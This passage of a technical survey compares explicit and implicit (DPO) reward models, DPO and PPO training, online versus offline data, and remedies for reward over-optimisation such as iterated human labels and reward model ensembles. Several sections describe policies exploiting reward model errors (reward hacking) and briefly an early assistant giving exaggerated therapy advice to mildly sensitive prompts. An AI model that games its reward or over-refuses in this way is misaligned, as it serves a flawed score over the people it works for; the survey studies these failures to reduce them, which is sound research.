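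The chat results are harder to interpret. The explicit models were more accurate on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both kinds, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit ones. The implicit models were less accurate mainly because their accuracy was already lower on the original test responses. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the same cause, since even those responses differ in wording from the training responses. Another possible explanation is that implicit models learn more slowly and had only 2,000 comparisons to learn from. Lin's team used at least 50 times as many from UltraFeedback and found a gap of only about two points on held-out comparisons from that dataset.

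When models trained on chat were tested on mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. For models trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy over the three tests of this kind averaged 72.0% for implicit rewards and 62.1% for explicit ones. When models trained on mathematics were tested on chat, both kinds scored between 43% and 49%, so neither was useful.

The researchers did not establish why implicit rewards do well under such domain shifts. The test results may need to be read with caution, because implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics, while those trained on mathematics scored 51.5%. Something other than mathematical correctness, such as the style of the solutions, may help to distinguish the preferred solutions from the rejected ones in that set.

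Lin's results are also inconclusive. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code (73.6% to 62.0%). When the same model was trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward was more accurate (83.0% to 71.7%), the reverse of what Razin's team found with that dataset. The advantage of implicit rewards under domain shift therefore seems to depend on the details of training.

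### Whether a judge must be able to generate

Lin and colleagues mention, as a conjecture, a different explanation for the gap that had circulated earlier. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so raising the score of a good response means raising the probability of writing it. Writing a good response is often harder than recognising one, and on this view implicit models judge worse because they have to learn both.

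Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can rank responses correctly even if it rarely generates correct ones. It can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β) over the reference model. The proof multiplies the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If δ and β are both 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. A model that initially found a correct answer once in a million attempts would still find one less than three times in a million, even though its implicit reward would rank every pair correctly.

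They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is very hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When they sampled one route from the implicit model for each of the 1,200 networks, none was valid.

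A random ordering of ten points has about a 1 in 181,000 chance of following a given cycle, so a policy could become many times better at finding routes and still produce no valid one in 1,200 attempts. This is consistent with the proof. The experiment shows that, at least in this artificial task, a model can judge routes accurately without generating valid ones. The double role could still make learning harder in ordinary language tasks.

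In two further checks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the gap remained both when the researchers removed π_ref from the implicit score and when they gave the explicit model the average representation of all the response's tokens instead of the last token's. A third kind of judge scores a response by the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the response to the prompt is good. Across the six language models, this judge was 71.4% accurate on UltraFeedback, much closer to the explicit models than to the implicit ones. Its score is also a token probability, but not the probability of the response's own tokens. This supports the view that the implicit models' weakness comes from scoring a response by its exact wording.

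### Released models on RMGAP

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 judges on a benchmark in which the best response depends on what the user asks for. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Each response has a prompt for which it is the most suitable of the four. A judge that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time.

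| Judge | Correct on pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (explicit, the most accurate on pairs) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B reward model (explicit) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B DPO policy (implicit) | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (explicit) | 50.0% | 25.2% |

The two Tulu 3 models share a base model, and the explicit reward model adapted to the prompt considerably better. However, Zhou and Li tested released models without matching their training data, so the gap may have other causes. Only two of the 24 judges were DPO policies. The result for RM-Mistral-7B also shows that a separate reward head does not guarantee sensitivity to the prompt.

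### From ranking to generation

Ranking accuracy gives limited information about what a policy generates. For example, the Hamiltonian cycle model ranked answers almost perfectly, but its policy never produced a correct one.

A policy can also be good when its implicit reward is a poor judge. Suppose that π_ref agrees in the original wordings 40% of the time, disagrees in the original wordings 40%, agrees in paraphrased wordings 10%, and disagrees in paraphrased wordings 10%. Training raises agreement in the original wordings to 97% and lowers disagreement in them to 0%. Paraphrased agreement falls to 1% and paraphrased disagreement to 2%. Because paraphrased agreement has fallen further, the implicit reward ranks the two paraphrases wrongly. But the policy now agrees 98% of the time, as the annotators wanted, and the wrong ranking does little harm because the policy uses the paraphrased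 wordings only 3% of the time.

For an explicit reward model, those errors matter if the policy later moves towards those wordings. The explicit models also spread their scores more widely, which usually speeds up policy training. On UltraFeedback's test set, their scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the implicit models.

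The accuracy tests all used responses written by people or other models, so none measured how well a DPO policy judges its own samples, the subject of the second approximation. An experiment by Lin's team comes closest, though it measured the result of training rather than accuracy. The team trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO, and trained an explicit reward model on the same comparisons. The DPO policy then generated eight responses to each of a new set of prompts. The team used either the policy's implicit reward or the explicit model to pick the best and worst of the eight, then trained the policy on those pairs with another round of DPO. They repeated the procedure with the updated policy. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

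| Judge | After the initial DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Labels from the explicit model improved the policy by almost four points, and labels from the implicit reward improved it by about one. One possible reason is that the implicit reward gives the highest scores to the responses whose probability the first round of DPO raised most, so its labels mainly push the policy further in the same direction. The explicit model is trained separately, so it can rank responses differently from the policy, and its labels can correct the policy.

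The experiment used one small language model, and the paper gives no margin of error for these win rates. Both policies were trained with DPO throughout, so the result supports using explicit reward models as a source of labels but doesn't show that reinforcement learning is a better way to use them.

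## Policies trained with and without a reward model compared, 2024 to 2026

Most direct comparisons of trained policies favour reinforcement learning with a reward model over DPO. In the broadest test, the advantage averaged less than one point. It was much larger on some tasks, while on others DPO did as well or better.

The comparisons often change two things at once. PPO uses a reward model and trains online, on responses the policy has just generated, while standard DPO has no reward model and trains offline, on a fixed set of responses. A better result for PPO doesn't by itself show which difference caused it.

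### Solutions that DPO allows and PPO does not

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that any policy PPO can reach by fully optimising a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss. This follows from the derivation of DPO, in which a reward model and its optimal policy fit the comparisons equally well. So if PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, DPO can arrive at the same bad policy.

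The theorem adds that DPO has further solutions that PPO cannot reach. In the proof, π_ref gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. The only comparison prefers the first response to the second. If the policy gives them probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

which is zero whenever b = 0. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. RLHF rules out the third response, because the KL penalty is infinite for anything π_ref cannot produce.

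A language model gives every response some probability, so this part of the theorem does not apply to it. If π_ref can produce every response and the networks can represent any function, the two sets of solutions are the same, because every DPO policy is the exact optimum of its own implicit reward. In practice, the result depends on which solution training finds.

Xu's team compared DPO and PPO using small networks and eight prompts, each with eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the training data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses that were not in the data, but PPO's KL penalty, which applies to the policy's own samples, kept their probability low.

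### Dialogue and safety

The team then trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the starting model's replies at 0.532, DPO's at 0.611 and PPO's at 0.718. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better for 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's better for 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human judges preferred PPO's replies 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

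For safety, the researchers used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons labelled separately for helpfulness and safety. They first fine-tuned the model on general instructions, and in some runs also on the dataset's safe responses. The table reports helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

| Method | Fine-tuning before preference training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
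|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | General instructions | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | General instructions and safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO | General instructions | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | General instructions and safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO's safety score rose 16 points when the starting model was closer to the data, while PPO's was already near the maximum. Both measures came from learned evaluation models, which may share errors with PPO's reward model and so inflate PPO's scores.

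Much of DPO's deficit in safety depended on which comparisons the researchers kept. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised its safety rate to 80.8% and its helpfulness to 2.46. Removing pairs in which both were safe as well raised safety to 95.8% but cut helpfulness to −2.86. PPO did worse than DPO on the same reduced data, with a safety rate of 94.9% and helpfulness of −8.04. The researchers suggest that its reward model had learned only about safety, so the policy could always score well by refusing. (The two methods may have started from different fine-tuned models in this test.)

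The paper's main safety benchmark compares the DPO policy trained on the reduced data with a PPO policy trained on the full data, so the comparison does not hold the data constant.

### Code

The largest differences were on APPS and CodeContests, two collections of programming problems. The table compares versions of Code Llama 34B. The APPS figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. Iterative DPO repeats DPO on new samples from the model being trained.

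| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. PPO did better, but this is little evidence about reward models because its reward came from running the programs on test cases. The results show what online training can do with a nearly perfect reward. Even with that reward, PPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning for the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 30.0% of introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% after it.

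A second APPS experiment, with Code Llama 13B, shows how much DPO depends on its starting point. When π_ref was the original pretrained model, DPO solved 0.24% of problems on average, compared with 12.8% when the researchers had first fine-tuned that model on solutions. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% in the same two cases.

The code results also depended heavily on how well the researchers tuned PPO. Their first version of PPO solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the supervised model. They reached 44.4% by normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better than expected each response is), using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model. On dialogue, the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so they explain little of its lead over DPO there. For DPO, the researchers tuned the batch size and compared three values of β, but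 reported only one learning rate.

### Data, algorithm and reward model varied separately

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with DPO and with PPO on the same preference data. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks in six categories: knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

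| Comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, though the difference was negligible on Anthropic's dialogues. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO scored 3.2 points higher when trained on UltraFeedback than when trained on the same number of Anthropic dialogues.

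The averages for each type of task hide a lot of variation between datasets. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe but DPO reduced safety more. DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness, mainly because of its eight-point lead on Nectar. The two methods were almost equal on knowledge and instruction following.

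Ivison and colleagues also changed the reward model but kept PPO and the prompts the same. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on about 260,000 comparisons instead of 61,000 raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the policy's average to 62.8, mostly through better results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As in the later study by Malik's team, reward models with higher benchmark scores did not reliably produce better policies.

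PPO also took far longer to train than DPO. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Generating new responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. When the researchers collected responses in batches eight times as large, training was five times faster, but the average score fell by 0.6 points, almost as much as PPO's average lead over DPO. They did not test whether DPO could catch up if given the same resources for more comparisons or a larger model.

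The comparison also depends on when training stops and the choice of benchmark. During three passes through the prompts with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but its ability to follow checkable instructions peaked after half a pass and its GSM8K score peaked after one.

### The same loss on different samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of sampling from the effect of the algorithm by training both an offline and an online policy with the IPO loss. The offline policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The online policy generated two new responses at each step, and a preference model trained on the same comparisons chose between them. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model supplied the original labels and evaluated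 the results. Most of the other models had 770 million parameters.

The online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, which covered summaries and dialogue, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The gap was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for Chatbot Arena and harmless dialogue. The researchers searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline policies, but used a single configuration for the online policies, which earlier work had tuned on summaries.

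This result is relevant to the second approximation. The preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the collected responses, and online training eventually over-optimised. Before that point, training on the preference model's imperfect judgements of new responses was still more useful than further training on the old responses.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether online training does better because it covers more kinds of response. They recorded every labelled pair from an online run and used those pairs for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. A little shuffling did no harm, so the samples need to be recent but not completely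 up to date.

Training on better responses did not close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting policy. Pairs helped more when at least one response came from the starting policy. This suggests that a pair is most useful when the policy is already likely to write one of the two responses, whatever their absolute quality.

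How much the order of the data matters depends on the loss. When ordinary supervised training on the better response in each pair replaced IPO, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, and on Chatbot Arena offline training did slightly better than online training at higher KL divergences. Increasing the policy size to as many as 11 billion parameters narrowed the original gap only slowly.

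The judge was a learned model, and the tests reused the training prompts, so the study provides little evidence about new kinds of prompt. It does show that sampling can matter even when the loss and the original comparisons are the same.

### Extra samples and the reward model's generalisation

One explanation for the online advantage is that a reward model may generalise to responses outside the preference data, which helps the policy only if its training includes such responses. Li, Xu and Yu (2023) call these extra responses and prompts "out-of-preference data" in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*. RLHF's objective is an average over prompts and the policy's responses, so more samples give a better estimate of it.

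In the example with three responses, a policy trained on a reward model that scores c correctly earns an average true reward of 0.67, compared with 0.27 for DPO with separate parameters. If the reward model badly overrates c, the policy earns −0.70.

Li and colleagues compared three methods on synthetic problems in which a policy sees a prompt and chooses a response. The first was DPO, the second trained on a reward model's scores for the policy's own responses, and the third did the same but added new prompts without preference labels. The third did best, even when the policy already had a good representation of the problem.

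Ivison's team tested how the choice of prompts for PPO training affects language models. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised accuracy on new GSM8K problems from 46% to 62%. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with prompts from any source other than UltraFeedback. A broader mixture with more mathematics and coding prompts gave no overall gain, and for a Llama 3 8B policy it lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9.

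These results fit the explanation, including its weak point, which is that extra samples help only if the second approximation is good enough for the reward model to judge them well. Otherwise, training on them does harm.

### Coverage

Song and colleagues offer an explanation that depends less on what the reward model knows. They assume that π_ref wrote the compared responses and define two conditions. Global coverage requires a number C such that

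π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy π. Local coverage requires the same inequality, with its own constant C_ε, but only for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most ε.

Global coverage is provably enough for DPO, and DPO can fail completely without it. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of δ on responses from π_ref, DPO falls short of the best policy on the KL-penalised objective by at most an amount proportional to C√δ. For RLHF, the corresponding bound is proportional to C_ε√δ, which is never larger than DPO's bound and may be much smaller.

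The difference comes from the KL penalty. Suppose that every learned reward lies between −R and R. The policy that RLHF finds must score at least as well on the learned objective as π_ref, which pays no penalty. The penalty β KL(π ‖ π_ref) therefore cannot exceed the possible gain in reward, which is 2R, and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward can be arbitrarily large for a response outside the data.

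The theory gives the direction of the difference but not its size. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, and the RLHF optimum could still give a response up to e^20, or about 485 million, times the probability that π_ref gives it. In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi say that online methods require coverage of the optimal policy alone, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. Song's team conjecture that ordinary RLHF has no useful guarantee under such a weak condition, because a KL penalty doesn't make the policy conservative enough.

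Song's team tested their explanation by adding the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), trains on the collected comparisons with the DPO loss. It also samples new responses from the policy, but uses them only to penalise the policy's KL divergence. No reward model scores the samples. The table gives averages over three runs on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

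| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

With Llama 3 8B, HyPO also achieved a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO, 30.7% compared with 28.4%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

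Since HyPO adds no judgements of new responses, its gains must come from a better penalty. PPO still had a higher win rate on the summaries in an earlier study with a similar set-up, so the penalty seems to explain only part of PPO's advantage. The shuffled data in Tang's experiment also suggest that wider coverage alone may not be enough, though a finite set of pairs from one online run would not satisfy global coverage.

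### The limits of the networks

In the analysis by Shi and colleagues, RLHF does better than DPO when only the policy network is limited, and worse when only the reward model is. They also examined online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy and obtains true preferences for them. If only the policy network is limited, online DPO can end up with the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring its updates close to those of RLHF. If both networks are limited in the same way, however, online DPO can do better than either RLHF or ordinary DPO.

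The results of Ivison's team agree with the theory in one respect. A larger reward model helped RLHF, but only slightly.

| Policy | DPO | PPO, reward model of the same size | PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | 61.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

(One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better than PPO with Llama 3, but its results show the opposite.)

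The theory predicts equal performance when the networks have matching limits, so it does not explain why PPO also performed better with a reward model of the same size. The difference must come from limited data, imperfect optimisation or a mismatch between the networks despite their equal size.

Shi's team also studied limited data, using an example in which the true reward is linear in d features but only k of them matter. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to d/n. Fitting a reward model to the best small set of features can reduce the error to about k log(d)/n. If five of 1,000 features matter, k log(d) is about 35, so the reward model needs roughly one twenty-ninth as many comparisons as DPO for the same error, ignoring constants. DPO cannot take advantage of this in the same way, because a reward that depends on few features may correspond to a policy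 in which many parameters have changed.

Searching over small sets of features becomes impractical when there are many features. A more practical method penalises large weights and has a guaranteed error of about √(k log(d)/n), which falls more slowly than d/n as data accumulate. In the same example, again ignoring constants, this guarantee is better than DPO's lower limit only up to about 29,000 comparisons. Ordinary reward model training also doesn't explicitly favour using few features, so the example shows that a statistical advantage is possible, not that RLHF systems have one.

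### Rewards that are simpler than policies

Swamy and colleagues propose a more general version of the same idea. In many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a reward model may be easier to learn from comparisons than a good policy, even when both networks can represent the same reward functions. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training searches among all policies that fit the comparisons.

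RLHF and DPO share an optimum in that case, so the explanation concerns which solution training finds from limited data. To test this explanation, Swamy's team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both online and offline training so that the optimiser could not explain the difference. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learned from the same comparisons.

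The experiments gave evidence against three simpler explanations for why online training performs better: that it only regularises the policy better, that it only makes optimisation easier, and that it only benefits from reward models' ability to learn from a wider range of data than policies can. The experiments did not rule out some contribution from each, and HyPO's results suggest that better regularisation does contribute.

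They also prove that some methods do not benefit from new samples. One version of the SPIN method treats a human-written answer as the winner and the policy's own sample as the loser. On average, its updates are identical to those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the human answers, so generating the samples takes extra compute with no benefit. In RLHF, by contrast, scores differ from one sample to another.

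If simple rewards explain PPO's advantage, that advantage should be largest where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. Ivison's team found roughly this pattern, with gains in coding and reasoning and almost none in knowledge. But their PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, which could produce the same pattern. In the earlier experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, the DPO model learned the simple reward as well as an explicit reward model did, but learning to check routes did not teach it to write them.

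## Collecting judgements on the policy's own samples, 2022 to 2026

Online training helps only while something judges the policy's new responses well, and a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the collected comparisons. Developers can instead collect new judgements during training from people, a stronger language model, the reward model itself or a program that checks answers. Any of these sources keeps the judged responses close to what the policy now writes, but the outcome depends on how well that source judges new responses.

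### New human labels in every round

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's preference models (their term for reward models) became less reliable at high scores. They attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good responses. Their remedy, iterated online RLHF, repeats three steps:

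1. Train the best policy possible with the current preference model.
2. Have crowdworkers compare that policy's responses.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones, then train a new preference model and a new policy.

In the example with three responses, a reward model that overrated c produced a policy that gives c 83% of the time. If annotators compare 50 pairs of this policy's responses, about 14 pairs will set c against a or b. The reward model predicts that c will win 12 of these, but under the true scores c wins about two. Because the policy overuses the response that the reward model overrates, the annotators' comparisons soon reveal the mistake.

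However, about 35 of the 50 pairs compare c with itself, so they provide no information about preferences. If one response in each pair came from the reference policy, about 31 pairs would compare c with a different response. Bai's team had the same concern, because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once, saved at different points in training and in different rounds.

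Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained without the new comparisons. But the new models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. The first used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. The second used the same number, split equally among those early responses, responses a preference model had picked from several samples, and responses from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data cannot explain this result. But the second dataset also contained better responses, so its resemblance to the policy's own output may not be the only cause.

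New comparisons also get harder to judge. The final preference model had trained on all three kinds of data, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 74% for the early responses to 70% for the selected ones and 67% for the RLHF policies' responses. Bai and colleagues attributed the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still did not match the preference model's predictions, and the team traced much of the mismatch to distribution shift.

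The usefulness of fresh labels also depends on what annotators are asked. To collect data on harmlessness, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two responses. The comparisons showed what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies then gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved this, and the team planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

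### Weekly labels for Llama 2

Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, in weekly batches. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when it is not trained on the latest policy's responses. Meta therefore gathered comparisons from its newest models before each of five rounds of training. The two responses in each pair came from different versions of the model, which made them less likely to be nearly identical.

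Meta's helpfulness reward model was also more accurate when annotators saw a larger difference between the two responses. It matched their preference for 80.7% of pairs in which they rated one response significantly better, and 54.7% of pairs in which they rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

When Meta trained the third version of the policy only on samples from the second, it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions largely fixed this. Meta also kept public comparisons of other models' responses in the reward model's data. It saw no harm from them and thought they might help prevent reward hacking.

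Weekly labelling doesn't remove the second approximation, because the policy still trains on unchecked scores between rounds. However, the reward model only has to generalise as far as the policy moves in one round, and the next batch of labels can correct its errors.

### Ensembles of reward models

A cheaper approach is to train several reward models and distrust the responses they disagree on. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

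Suppose all five models score a at 1.10, and c is again the bad response. The last column subtracts half the variance, the multiple that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling.

| The five scores for c | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, every rule ranks c below a, although two of the five models would have ranked c first. In the second row, all five models make the same mistake and no rule corrects it.

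The experiments followed the design of Gao's team, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and smaller proxies. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, they saw no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty, but they did when they used the mean with noisy labels. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved on a single reward model's final gold score by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy.

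Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which did lower the policy's final gold score. This fits the earlier finding that a KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early.

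Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces them with one model that has three linear heads. Under PPO, this model performed about as well as three separate reward models, and both led to less over-optimisation than one standard reward model. But the three heads use the same internal representation, so they are likely to share any error that comes from it.

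### Errors that every reward model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed why shared errors survive. In their simplest model, reward model j makes the error s + u_j on a response, where s is common to all J models and u_j is its own. If these parts are independent,

Var(mean error) = Var(s) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding models reduces the second part of the error but leaves Var(s) unchanged. Disagreement among the models does not depend on s, so they can all agree and still be wrong.

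No analysis of the scores alone can find s, the error that the reward models share. Suppose that every reward model adds one point to responses that contain an apology. If people really did value an apology at one point, accurate reward models would give the same scores. Only outside evidence, such as new human labels or a reliable check, can distinguish the two cases.

Correlation between errors therefore limits how much an ensemble can help. If the average correlation is ρ, J models reduce the variance of the error as much as

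J / ( 1 + (J − 1)ρ )

independent models would. When ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. In a test with real judges, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

If an ensemble's errors are normally distributed with variance v, the best-scoring of K candidates has a score that exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any offset shared by every response to the prompt. If each reward model's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, the limit for 1,000 candidates is 3.7 points with one reward model, 2.9 with five and 2.6 with infinitely many.

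In another test, five judges scored 32 answers that a 360-million-parameter model had written to each of 120 school mathematics problems. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, and choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct one for 10%. That was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge (95% interval, 0.3 to 5.8). The mean also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. No other way of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or penalising disagreement, clearly beat the mean. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the test provides little evidence about stronger policies.

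Afrin and Shihab also describe earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles do better when their members already differ before preference training. Even then, all members shared some failures, which policies could exploit.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also show where a better judge is worth the extra computation. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined a fast preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before giving a verdict. The preference model also estimates how unlike its training data each pair is. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

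The researchers used comparisons because uncertainty is hard to define for individual scores. Two reward models can give very different scores that imply the same preferences. The training algorithm also needs only the differences between scores, because it rewards each response for how far it scores above the other responses to the same prompt.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter preference model on about 6,800 comparisons and tested the combination on RewardBench. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

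| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending only the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave most of the benefit with less than half the calls. This worked less well on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets attractive style against correct content. The preference model alone was right on 44.9% of these pairs, which is worse than guessing. Sending 44.1% of the benchmark's pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 65.3%, while sending all of them gave 78.9%. The preference model must therefore have been wrong on many pairs whose uncertainty was too low for them to be sent.

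The gains were smaller in policy training. Without the stronger judge, the trained policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1%. The win rate was 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and 28.5% when it judged a similar number of random pairs. When it judged only 6.4% of pairs, chosen at random, the win rate fell to 26.5%. A better judge should not make the policy worse, so differences of one or two points may be largely noise.

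Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators instead and adding their labels to the training data. That would make the method a selective form of iterated RLHF, in which people judge only the responses that are unlike the preference model's training data.

### A reward model that labels its own training data

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, try to improve the reward model with no outside judge. Their method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, V(x), which estimates the average score of the current policy's responses to prompt x. A response's advantage is its own score minus this average:

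A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x)

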